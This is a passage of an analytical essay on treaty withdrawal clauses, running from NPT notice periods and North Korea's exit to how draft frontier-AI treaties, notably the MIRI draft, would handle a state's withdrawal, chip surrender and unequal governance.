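So the trade-off between joining and leaving may be less severe than it appears. Negotiators could keep the right to leave, to reassure a state considering joining, but require longer notice so that the states around it feel safer too. This evidence comes from environmental treaties, where a sudden exit means extra pollution or overfishing. It also mainly concerns signing, which does not yet bind a state. A government that fears invasion may care much more about being able to leave quickly.

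### How much warning does a notice period give?

A longer notice period helps the remaining parties only if it gives them time they would not otherwise have. Suppose a state gives notice because it wants a nuclear weapon. Let N be the notice period, T the time it needs to build the weapon, and R the time other states need to respond by sanctions, force or a deal. Their response succeeds only if they have more time than R before the weapon is ready. The table sets N at three months and measures time from the day of notice.

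| When the work starts | Time the others have | If T is 12 months | If T is 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the notice period ends | N + T | 15 months | 9 months |
| On the day of notice | T | 12 months | 6 months |
| Five months before notice, in secret | T − 5 | 7 months | 1 month |

Say the others need eight months. If the weapon takes twelve months to build, they have enough time whenever the work starts on or after the day of notice, so the notice period makes no difference. If it takes six months, they have enough time only if the state waits until the three-month notice period has ended. More generally, notice changes the outcome only when T is no longer than R, N + T is longer than R, and the state waits.

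Raising the notice period from three months to a year would add nine months to the first row and nothing to the other two. A very long notice period might make early work more tempting, since a government that felt threatened would not want to stay defenceless for years.

Inspection makes waiting likely, because a state that starts early while inspectors are in the country risks discovery. The others can begin to respond on the day the inspectors report the work. If inspectors discovered the secret work in the third row one month after it began, the others would have eleven months instead of seven, or five instead of one. Without inspectors, other governments cannot tell which row applies, and a cautious one will assume the worst.

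Under the NPT, inspectors may watch during the notice period, when a law-abiding state would not yet be building weapons, but they must leave just as it becomes free to build them. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) wants this loophole closed soon. The timing is a good argument for the proposals to continue safeguards after withdrawal. Such safeguards would let other governments know how much of T was left, although they would not lengthen it.

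Each step of lawful enrichment also shortens T, the time a state would need to finish a weapon. With enough highly enriched uranium in storage, that might be only months, and most of the warning would then have to come from N, the notice period.

### Did the world run out of time in North Korea?

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, 45 months after it announced its withdrawal. The three-month notice period was a small part of that time, and it provided less than three months of useful warning. North Korea had expelled the inspectors before it gave notice, and it restarted its reactor during the notice period. It had also done years of earlier work and already had thousands of spent fuel rods from which it could extract plutonium.

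Forty-five months would normally be enough to organise sanctions, and the Security Council took only five days when it finally imposed them. Until then its members, above all China and Russia, had not agreed on them, and a two-year notice period would not have changed that. R in the model was therefore not really a length of time, since the Council did not act until the nuclear test had changed its members' minds.

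Other countries had much less time to act on the plutonium. North Korea later said it had finished reprocessing its roughly 8,000 stored rods by the end of June 2003, less than six months after its announcement. If that was true, any plan to secure the plutonium, by force or by a quick deal, had to succeed before then. After separating the plutonium, North Korea could hide it almost anywhere. Continued inspection would have helped, and a longer notice period might have too, if North Korea had respected it.

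In 1993, talks led North Korea to suspend its first notice of withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, which suggests that a notice period can be useful when both sides want a deal. The deadline may have helped the talks, so a much longer notice period would not necessarily have produced a better result.

In April 2003 du Preez and Potter thought that North Korea's neighbours, which had stayed in the treaty, were unlikely to change course in the short to medium term. They also thought that Japan might seek some nuclear capability if North Korea reprocessed plutonium or tested a weapon, and that this could lead China to enlarge its arsenal. North Korea did both. China has since built many more warheads, for reasons that have more to do with the United States. But Japan and South Korea are still non-nuclear-weapon states, and Taiwan has no bomb either.

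This restraint is encouraging for the NPT, but the treaty alone does not explain it. Du Preez and Potter expected the neighbours to hold back because they had American protection, and thought South Korea's and Taiwan's restraint depended on American influence in the region. Polls in South Korea have repeatedly found majorities in favour of a national nuclear weapon. North Korea's exit made the treaty less valuable to South Koreans, but their alliance with the United States made up for much of the loss. A state without such an ally would have had to bear the loss alone.

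### How other states have left arms treaties

Other withdrawals help to separate what is peculiar to North Korea from what happens when states leave arms treaties generally.

| Withdrawal | Notice period | Date of notice | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | Two years | 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 |
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Six months | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
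| United States, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Six months | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
| Lithuania, Convention on Cluster Munitions | Six months | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, landmine convention | Six months | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland, landmine convention | Six months | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland, landmine convention | Six months | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

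Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty is the closest case to a non-nuclear-weapon state leaving the NPT because of its rank. The 1922 treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japanese naval officers came to resent the ratio, and in 1934 Japan asked for a common upper limit. The other two refused, and Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) analyses the concessions that states make to reach agreement with a rising power, but in 1934 the United States and Britain made none that Japan would accept.

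The two-year notice period worked roughly as in the first row of the model. Japan laid down the giant battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, after the treaty had ended, and the ship entered service in December 1941. The other navies therefore had almost seven years from the day of notice to respond. Japan had begun design work in 1934 and kept the ship's size secret, but the United States still had ample time to lay down new battleships, and in 1940 Congress approved a far larger fleet.

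The response produced the ships but did not keep the peace. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944, well below the ratio Japan had rejected. Many historians count this among the reasons Japan attacked when it did. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo had originally accepted the ratio because he thought Japan could not win an unlimited race against American industry. An unequal treaty may still leave the lower-ranked state in a better position than it would have without one.

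No party could stay in the Washington treaty after Japan left, because one state's notice ended it for all of them. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936 with "escalator" clauses, which allowed them larger guns and ships if a state outside the treaty did not accept the limits. They used these clauses in 1937 and 1938. The NPT has no similar clause, so if a neighbour leaves and builds a bomb, a party that wants to respond by building its own has to leave too. The withdrawal clause, Article X.1, protects such a state when others leave, and removing it would make staying more dangerous.

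Ahlström notes that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty because its planned missile defences would have violated it. Its realistic alternatives were to give up the plans, renegotiate the treaty or break it. Russia, the only other party, called the withdrawal a mistake. The day after it took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force. But Russia had already signed a new reduction treaty with the United States in May 2002. A small American defence did not threaten Russia's large arsenal, so Russia had no urgent need to respond. In 2018, however, President Putin presented several new nuclear delivery systems as an answer to the American withdrawal.

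Ahlström found that neither the United States in 2002 nor North Korea in 2003 had suffered negative consequences for leaving, and he feared that this would make it easier for other states to leave. He was writing before the sanctions on North Korea. The later withdrawals are consistent with his fear, but each also had its own cause.

The INF treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave because, it said, Russia had deployed a banned missile. Russia denied this. If the accusation was correct, the treaty had been failing for years before anyone left it. The United States tested a missile of the banned type on 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended. It could do this so soon because the treaty allowed research, which the United States had begun in 2017.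 Almost all of Russia's warning therefore came from the six months' notice and from American announcements about the research.

The allies in Europe and Asia who live within range of the missiles banned by the INF Treaty were not parties to it. They had relied on the treaty for three decades but had no right to be notified of a withdrawal.

The states that left the landmine and cluster munitions conventions acted out of fear of Russia, which had never joined either one. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all border Russia and gave its war against Ukraine as their reason. No state had left either convention before. The five departures from the landmine convention within about two months look like the group exits that Helfer inferred from his data, in which a treaty turns out badly for several parties at once.

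Notice gives almost no useful warning here. A state can buy or make mines quickly, so T is close to zero, and Lithuania said it had never possessed cluster munitions. The remaining parties also have little to fear from Finnish mines on the Russian border. But they lose the expectation that a state that has renounced these weapons will not take them up again when it feels threatened. About 160 states remain in the landmine convention, and most have no neighbour comparable to Russia.

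Under the landmine convention, but not the NPT, a state that is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends cannot leave until the conflict is over. Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw in time, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. Several parties objected that the convention does not permit this. The restriction protects civilians, but such restrictions may also lead some governments that fear a war to withdraw before it starts.

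### What does one withdrawal in over fifty years prove?

The NPT's one withdrawal is more than most treaties have had, but fewer than the average rate would predict. By 2004, 96.5 per cent of the postwar multilateral treaties in Helfer's count had never lost a party. But his totals come to about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications, and at that rate a treaty with 191 ratifications would have lost about nine parties. Neither comparison is very good, because few of those treaties required states to give up the most powerful weapon they could have.

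North Korea's exit shows that when one state uses a right to leave, others need not follow. Its neighbours stayed in the treaty, even though they had a nuclear-armed former member next to them and the same clause would have let them leave. The number of nuclear-armed states has also remained low. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) notes that the NPT is widely credited with keeping the number far below Cold War projections. It has this reputation even though every party has always had a right to leave.

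But a count of exits misses states that broke the treaty while still members. Iraq worked secretly on a bomb in the 1980s, and Libya had a secret programme until it gave it up in December 2003, but neither gave notice of withdrawal. Helfer asks why a government would withdraw publicly if it could cheat in private with little risk of discovery, and both governments evidently preferred to cheat. This was worse for their neighbours than an exit, because secret work gives no warning until it is discovered. Withdrawals may be rare partly because states that wanted nuclear weapons chose to hide their work instead.

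The number also doesn't show that the right to leave has done the other parties little harm. A single exit can do great damage if the state that leaves builds dozens of warheads. Some of the damage would also be hard to see. For example, a government might keep a plutonium or enrichment programme that it would have dropped if it had trusted its neighbours to stay.

It is even harder to know what would have happened without the clause. If Italy, West Germany and others had stayed outside, the treaty might have had a firmer promise from fewer states, without some of those most able to build a bomb. I would guess that the clause has helped the NPT more than it has hurt it, but that guess depends on reading the 1960s correctly and on a single withdrawal, by an isolated country that had already broken its promises. The remaining parties would learn much more about how safe they are if a state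 in good standing left and had allies willing to defend its decision.

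## How would proposed AI treaties restrict withdrawal?

By the autumn of 2026, governments had not concluded any treaty limiting the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They had agreed to some voluntary accords and a convention on AI and human rights that had not entered into force, and researchers had drafted several treaties. The grounds for withdrawal in these drafts come from the NPT, but the notice periods range from four to twelve months. Only one draft would require a withdrawing state to give up its AI chips.

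### What can a state leave today?

A government can leave a voluntary accord by ceasing to follow it. In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements need no withdrawal clause because they are not legally binding.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 35 allows any party to leave at any time without giving a reason (Council of Europe, 2024). Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the notice was received, so the wait is between three and four months.

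Nobody can use this clause yet because the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The European Union, which is not a member, ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October it was still the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. The other signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada.

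The convention can allow such an easy exit because it requires little that affects other states' security. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it does not limit the training of frontier models. A government that left could treat people under its own jurisdiction worse, but its neighbours would not need months of warning.

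Easy exit has not brought quick ratification either. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the delay. He calls the convention "expressive hard law" because governments gain a good reputation by signing it, while its institutions have yet to start work. Ratification may also require a vote in parliament or new national laws. The delay is therefore only weak evidence against Helfer's argument that allowing withdrawal attracts members.

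### The drafts, clause by clause

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft treaty for frontier AI, would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that computers perform in training a model. Its withdrawal clause closely follows the NPT's, including the supreme-interests condition and the duty to describe the extraordinary events. A withdrawing state must give six months' notice, twice what the NPT requires. It has to notify only the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, which is roughly what Brazil wanted for the NPT in 1968.

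Miotti puts no condition on hardware, so a departing state would keep all its chips and could train any model it wanted once the six months were over.

A much stricter draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) aims to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues fear that such AI would cause human extinction, and they think the halt might have to last for decades.

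The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would carry out inspections. The cap on training would again be 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4, as estimated in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Members could keep running existing AI models, but any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

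Article XV of this draft, on withdrawal, copies the first sentence of the NPT's clause, including the words "if it decides", so it would carry over the dispute about who judges a state's reasons. It omits the NPT's third sentence, so a departing state would not have to say which extraordinary events led it to withdraw. The state would have to give the Technical Body twelve months' notice and, during that time, cooperate in certifying that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI systems after it leaves.

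A withdrawing state would have to send all its monitored chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After it left, the remaining members could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

These terms seem to be stable. MIRI repeats the twelve months and the duty to cooperate, and Scher and colleagues published a conference version of the proposal in July 2026. *Article XV*, a web version of the clause from If Anyone Builds It, differs mainly in assigning supervision to a single agency, whereas the paper also involves the members of the Executive Council.

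Finke accepts a similar cap on training but limits the agreement to five years. A new organisation would use that time to work out the conditions under which development could safely resume. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Until then, a state could withdraw over extraordinary events on four months' notice. Finke's survey of earlier treaties wrongly gives the NPT's notice period as six months instead of three, but the recommendation does not depend on that figure.

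| Text | Duration | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Hardware condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | No end date | None needed | Three to four months | None |
| Miotti | No end date | Supreme interests, with a statement of events | Six months | None |
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | Supreme interests, no statement required | Twelve months | Remove or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
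| Finke | Five years, then two more if the parties agree | Extraordinary events | Four months | None |

Because Finke's agreement has a fixed term, a government that has merely grown tired of it can wait for it to end instead of withdrawing. It can also bargain over the extension, as NPT parties could until 1995. Under the other two drafts, such a government can leave only by declaring an emergency. But as Finke acknowledges, a fixed term also lets AI developers who expect the agreement to lapse spend its last months preparing to race.

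### What would a departing state have to give up?

A state that leaves the NPT becomes free to do what the treaty forbade. Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a state that left would instead lose the right members have to keep large data centres and run existing models in them. Scher and colleagues write that departing nations "forgo the right to AI infrastructure", and they acknowledge that the measures go beyond any earlier withdrawal clause they could readily find.

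France's 2004 proposal for the NPT is the closest precedent, but it covered only what a state had acquired from others while it was a party. Article XV would also cover chips that the state had designed and made itself, and any it owned before joining.

The draft treaty requires a state to give up its AI chips before withdrawing, because inspectors would normally lose access once it left. Scher and colleagues considered the objection that letting members keep chips makes breakout too quick, and that destroying them all would be safer. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to prevent a dash for superintelligence.

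The duty to remove monitored clusters does not cover small ones. A state could withdraw with any number of separate clusters of 16 H100s, and afterwards no rule would stop it from connecting them. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training. One cluster of 16 would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but a hundred connected clusters would take about a week. The broader duty to certify that the state cannot build dangerous systems would presumably cover this case, so the inspectors would have to count the small clusters too.

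A state that gives notice and then refuses to hand anything over is a harder problem. Article XV obliges it to cooperate but does not require the certificate before it can leave. Lawyers disagreed over a similar question in North Korea's case, where the NPT's notice period could be read as a condition of leaving or as a promise. If surrender is only a promise, a state that keeps its chips breaks the agreement but still leaves after twelve months. If the certificate is a condition, whoever issues it can keep the state in by withholding it. Germany's proposal to bar any NPT party accused of a violation from leaving had the same flaw, because an accuser could keep a state in.

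The problem would be worst if the United States or China gave notice. Either would keep its seat on the Executive Council during the twelve months, and Article XV does not suspend its vote, so it could block approval of every place its chips might go. It would still have to disable the chips, but nobody could easily force it to.

### Protective Actions against a state that has left

Article XII of the same draft backs these duties by letting members take what it calls Protective Actions. They may act on credible evidence that any state, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence or imminently intends to. Except in emergencies, they must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they may sabotage AI projects by hacking, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force. The action must be proportionate and stop when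 the threat has gone, and the Executive Council reviews it.

Members agree not to treat such an action as aggression. That promise can bind them only while they are members, so a state that had left could call an attack on its data centres aggression and respond accordingly. Whether the attack was lawful would depend on the UN Charter, which permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Article XII invokes self-defence on the grounds that the speed of the threat may require states to act early. Many lawyers would doubt that training an AI model counts as an actual or imminent armed attack.

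Scher and colleagues cite Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. The resolution supports only part of their claim, because it rests on the Council's own powers and did not authorise force. They also cite the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which shows that states sometimes take such action but not that they have a right to.

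The threat might still work, because a government that expected its data centres to be bombed would have good reason to surrender them in an orderly way. The draft states that cooperation helps both sides avoid Article XII. But Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea. A nuclear-armed country that believed its supreme interests were at stake would be much harder to frighten, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons.

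### Why one draft wants twelve months and another four

The two notice periods address different concerns. Scher and colleagues want a long notice period to protect the states that stay, since it would allow time to remove the departing state's chips. They also fear that if one country withdraws to race towards superintelligence, others will follow.

Finke worries about a state that never joined the treaty. In this scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed, and an outsider that used to be far behind has obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build the data centre. The signatories need to be free of the limit soon enough to stay ahead of the outsider, so a short notice period for withdrawal protects a threatened party.

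Finke sets the notice period at four months to match the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre, which took about that long according to data Finke takes from the research group Epoch AI. In the same data, the fastest planned build of a very large data centre, one drawing a gigawatt of power, would take twelve months.

This leaves no time for anyone to notice the construction. Suppose the outsider starts building on 1 January and finishes on 1 May. A signatory discovers the site on 1 February and gives notice of withdrawal the same day. With a four-month notice period, the signatory is free of the treaty on 1 June, a month after the outsider could begin training. With a twelve-month period, it is free the following February, nine months after the outsider could begin. If the outsider needs a full year to build, a signatory with a four-month notice period is free seven months before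 the site is finished, but one with a twelve-month period is still bound until a month after.

A month's delay may not matter much to a country with more chips and better researchers. Finke also concedes that the four months are based on the pessimistic assumption that signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. If they could track chips around the world, they would see the threat before construction began and could allow a longer notice period. Faster construction would require a shorter one.

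Withdrawing under the MIRI draft would not help a state in this position, whatever the notice period, because the state would have to surrender the chips it wanted to use against the outsider. The draft instead calls for the members to stop the outsider together, first by refusing to sell it chips and in the end by force if necessary. If a government doubted that the other members would act, it would have a strong reason to demand Finke's terms before it signed, or to break the agreement instead of leaving it.

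Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement could build frontier AI. One reason Finke gives is the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but that treaty let any party end it on or after December 31, 1936, with two years' notice and without giving a reason. The treaty is a better precedent for a fixed first term during which no party may leave, and a five-year agreement could easily include one.

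Even without a withdrawal clause, a state may leave a treaty under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Finke thinks the rise of a capable outsider is a likely example of such a change. The argument would be stronger if the negotiators had dropped the withdrawal clause because they believed no such outsider could appear. The other parties would probably dispute the argument, and the treaty would set no notice period for a state leaving on this ground.

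Negotiators could also address the two fears separately. An AI agreement could copy the escalator clauses of the 1936 naval treaty and raise its cap for all members if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was close to the frontier, while keeping a long notice period for withdrawal. Such a clause would fit the MIRI draft, which lets the head of the Technical Body change important thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency before the Executive Council has to approve the change. But a higher cap might restart the race among the members.

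### How much warning would the others get?

The warning-time model used earlier for the NPT shows what surrendering chips would add. T is again the time the departing state needs to build what the treaty forbids, and the other parties again need eight months to respond.

For AI, T is harder to estimate than for a bomb. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would cross the legal limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three hours. But the other states fear a dangerous system, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training that would take. The table assumes three months in a data centre that already exists, and adds Finke's four months if the state has to build one.

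| What the departing state does | T | Warning with 12 months' notice | Warning with 4 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its chips and starts on the day of notice | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Keeps its chips and waits until the notice ends | 3 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| Surrenders its chips, then imports new ones and builds a data centre | 7 months | 19 months | 11 months |
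| Surrenders its chips and has to create its own chip industry | About 10 years | About 11 years | A little over 10 years |

If a withdrawing state keeps its chips, twelve months' notice gives the others enough warning only if that state waits out the notice period. Four months' notice is too short even then. Under either treaty, the state could finish before the others had organised a response.

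Surrender improves the result in both columns, but how much depends on whether the state can buy replacements. If it can, and it constructs the new building during the notice period, T falls back to three months and the third row becomes the same as the second. The ten-year figure comes from Scher and colleagues, who use it for a world that has shut down its existing chips and chip factories. It would apply to a single departing state only if no other country sold it chips or let smugglers supply it. The ban on exporting chips to non-members is therefore as important to the warning time as the surrender.

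Article XV sets no deadline within the twelve months for shipping out the chips, so a state could keep its clusters running until the eleventh month, long enough for several three-month training runs. Inspectors should notice a run, but the state could expel them, as North Korea did before giving notice in 2003. A state that did so in the second month would be back in the situation described in the first row of the table. Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring the state to switch off its largest clusters within days of giving notice and ship them later.

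Even a complete surrender of computing hardware would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁴ FLOP to reach would take 10²² after a little over four years, and a cluster of 16 H100s could do that much computing in about a week. Their draft treaty restricts research partly to prevent this decline in computing needs. But a state that had left could resume the research without large clusters, and its engineers would still have their knowledge.

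### Devices that would not need the leaver's cooperation

All this assumes that a state will hand over its most valuable machines during a dispute serious enough to make it leave. Scher and colleagues list three ways to avoid relying on that, but include none of them in the draft.

The first is a mutual shut-off device. American and Chinese officials would install switches inside each other's chip clusters, so that either government could permanently disable the other's chips. This would immediately move a departing state from the second row of the table to the third or fourth. But a shut-off command has to reach the chip, and the owner might block it. Either government could also use the switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan, and would then expect the other to retaliate.

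Under the second option, manufacturers would build a lock into every new AI chip, and the chip would run only while several parties kept approving its licence. If a state left, the others would stop approving. The owner could defeat an off switch by cutting the chip's connection, but a licensed chip would stop when it received no approval. The length of the licence limits what a departing state can do. If licences last one month and a dangerous training run takes three, the state cannot finish a run that it starts after the last renewal. The locks would not affect chips made before the rule began.

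The third is to put important data centres in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

| Measure | Does it exist? |
|---|---|
| Removing or destroying chips under inspection | Possible now, if the state allows it |
| Finding large data centres by satellite and power use | Possible now |
| Locating chips through their built-in software | Proposed in 2025 as an update that owners could refuse |
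| Mutual shut-off devices | Proposed only |
| Chips that need several parties' licences | Proposed only, for new chips |
| Data centres held in third countries | Needs no new technology, but no treaty provides for it |

Scher and colleagues suggest that the missing devices would need only "a little technological investment". That seems optimistic, because they also write that current chips could probably not resist tampering by a determined government, that methods for checking a chip's use remotely are at an early stage, and that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. A departing government would own the buildings, employ the engineers and have a strong reason to disable the devices. Finke's proposal assumes that signatories cannot halt one another's AI development, which is the safer basis for a treaty signed in the next few years.

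Hosting data centres abroad avoids the technical problem, but the host government must be willing to act. Just after the United States or China had declared its supreme interests to be in danger, the host would have to seize or destroy that country's data centres.

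## Would those restrictions make unequal ranks in AI permanent?

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans every country from building superintelligence, so it has no equivalent of the NPT's five permitted nuclear arsenals. But the United States and China would govern the agreement together, and no other party could outvote them, change the text, or leave and keep its large chip clusters. Unless negotiators altered the draft, this inequality would last as long as the two governments wanted.

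### What only the United States and China could do

The Executive Council starts with these two members. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with power or leverage over AI may join later, but MIRI writes that the two may be its members "initially and perhaps ultimately". The text has no procedure for adding a seat, so the two existing members would presumably decide whether to add one.

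| Matter | United States and China | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the agreement | Both must agree, and the change then takes effect | May send suggestions |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Both must agree | May request one |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | An inspector from each must approve in writing | Must seek approval |
| Information the inspectors collect | Receive all of it | Have no matching right |
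| Supply of chip-making equipment to a member | Both must agree | May ask for it |
| Removal of a departing state's chips | Oversee it and approve the destination | Must cooperate if they leave |
| Regular budget | Pay for it | Pay nothing |

Scher and colleagues have practical reasons for this design. Neither government would trust the other, or an international body, to report violations honestly, so each would use its own intelligence agencies to verify compliance. AI also changes quickly, and two governments can revise an agreement faster than 190 can.

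But under the inspection rule, either government can block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under that convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it, and neither the country requesting the inspection nor the country to be inspected may vote.

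The MIRI draft's amendment rule is harsher than the NPT's, under which a change binds only the states that ratify it. The draft requires the Council to send every party the proposed amendment with an explanation, but the change takes effect once the Council's members agree. A country could join and later be bound by different terms, which it could refuse only by withdrawing.

The Council could refuse to let a member buy chip-making equipment merely because it suspects the member might withdraw, since Article VI tells it to consider that risk before allowing a purchase. The Council may also cap AI chip production so that a state that left would need longer to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry with the coalition's help and then leaves.

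### What a departing state would not get back

Before joining, a country could buy as many chips as it could afford and train any model on them. Leaving would not restore that freedom, because of the surrender terms and the ban on exports to non-members.

A country that left would also be worse off than one that had never joined. A country that stayed outside would face the same import ban and the same threat of Protective Actions, but it would have kept the chips it already had. MIRI expects such stocks to dwindle as chips wear out and become obsolete. That takes years, so a government that had many chips and doubted that it would stay might prefer never to join. Helfer described this problem, in which strict exit terms keep out states that are unsure they will stay.

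Scher and colleagues accept this because they think no state, inside or outside the agreement, can be allowed to create superintelligence or weaken the world's ability to prevent it. If the danger is as great as they believe, a departing country has no legitimate freedom to recover. They also estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. On that estimate, a middle-sized country that left with its chips would endanger a halt meant to last for decades.

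Their reason supports taking away the means of training a dangerous model, but it does not explain why two governments alone should decide where the chips go, or why a departing state should receive nothing for them.

### Is this the NPT's inequality again?

A critic could say that it is worse. Ordinary parties could not amend the agreement, and they could not realistically leave it because they would lose infrastructure that their economies might by then depend on. This fits the definition of a locked-in hierarchy, in which lower-ranked members have no practical way to change their rank or escape.

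Most governments would also have had little say in the terms. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that the vast majority of states take no direct part in international discussions of AI, although an effective regime would need to be global. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that controls built into hardware could leave poorer countries with a verification system they "can use but cannot govern". The MIRI draft would put most rich countries in that position too.

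The best reply is that the leading states would give up the same thing as everyone else. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that the agreement differs from a non-proliferation treaty because it would stop superpowers and international companies, as well as terrorists and rogue states, from developing superintelligence. The essay compares it to a wartime alliance between rivals, which lasts only as long as the threat. A state without nuclear weapons must trust five others under the NPT to use theirs responsibly, whereas no party to this draft agreement could use the forbidden technology as leverage over another.

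The United States and China would arguably give up the most, since they are closest to building it. This makes the argument from danger much stronger here than under the NPT.

Even under equal limits, the parties would remain unequal, because the agreement would freeze AI development at a point where American and Chinese companies were ahead. Members could keep running existing models, but Article XIII gives them no access to a model someone else trained unless its owner agrees. Sensitive sites such as military data centres might also get lighter foreign inspection, and the two leading powers probably have the most of these. Scher and colleagues admit that treating members differently could hurt the agreement if governments saw this as unfair.

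The amendment rule is a bigger weakness in the reply. Amendments need only the Council's consent, so Washington and Beijing could agree to exempt a joint project and keep the ban for everyone else. Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end once there is a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution, but the draft does not specify who would own or control it. If the two founders did, the agreement would have become much like the NPT, and the other members would already have put their chips under supervision.

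So the reply answers the charge that the draft gives two countries a privileged right to superintelligence, at least while the draft's text stays the same, but it leaves open the complaint about who can change that text. On the four-part test for a right to leave, the draft does worst on equal conditions and on prompting reform.

### Five ways to keep exit meaningful, and their cost in safety

A fixed term, like the five years that Finke proposes, would let ordinary parties bargain over renewal. But the ban might lapse before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

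The voting rule for renewal matters as much as the expiry date. The smallest party can end the ban if renewal must be unanimous, but if only the two leading powers must agree, the others gain nothing from the renewal vote. A safer version would let the Council's special powers expire unless renewed, while keeping the limits on training in force. The two governments would then need the support of a majority of the other parties every few years to keep their position. Negotiators would need to name a replacement council in advance, or a failed vote would leave the inspectors without direction. A larger council would react more slowly to new technology.

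To make exit conditions bind the leading states equally, negotiators could suspend the Council vote of a leading state that gave notice of withdrawal, so that it could not block the removal of its own chips. The Council would then need more than two members, because suspending one of two would leave its rival in sole charge. If the rule worked, it would make everyone safer, but the United States or China might refuse to sign, or might sign and then break the agreement when it had to hand over its data centres.

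Forethought, a research group, mentions putting American data centres where others could easily attack them, so that weaker states could hold a leading one to a deal. That might make enforcement more equal, but it could also tempt someone to strike first in a crisis.

Negotiators could instead make the terms equally lenient by letting every departing state keep its chips, as Finke proposes. The remaining states would then have too little warning of a dangerous training run.

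A treaty could give states the right to leave if a leading state breaks the limits. Burma wanted the NPT to link exit to disarmament in a similar way. The MIRI draft probably already lets a state leave over such a breach, because each party decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy. But the departing state would still have to surrender its chips, so the new right would add something only if it let the state keep them.

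This is the most dangerous of the five changes. A single violation could release every large cluster in the coalition just when a race was most likely, and a false accusation might do the same. A narrower right would let the departing state keep its chips at home, switched off and under seal, until the leading state returned to compliance. The departing state would still own the chips, and the other states would have some protection, although a government willing to break the seals could start training AI within days.

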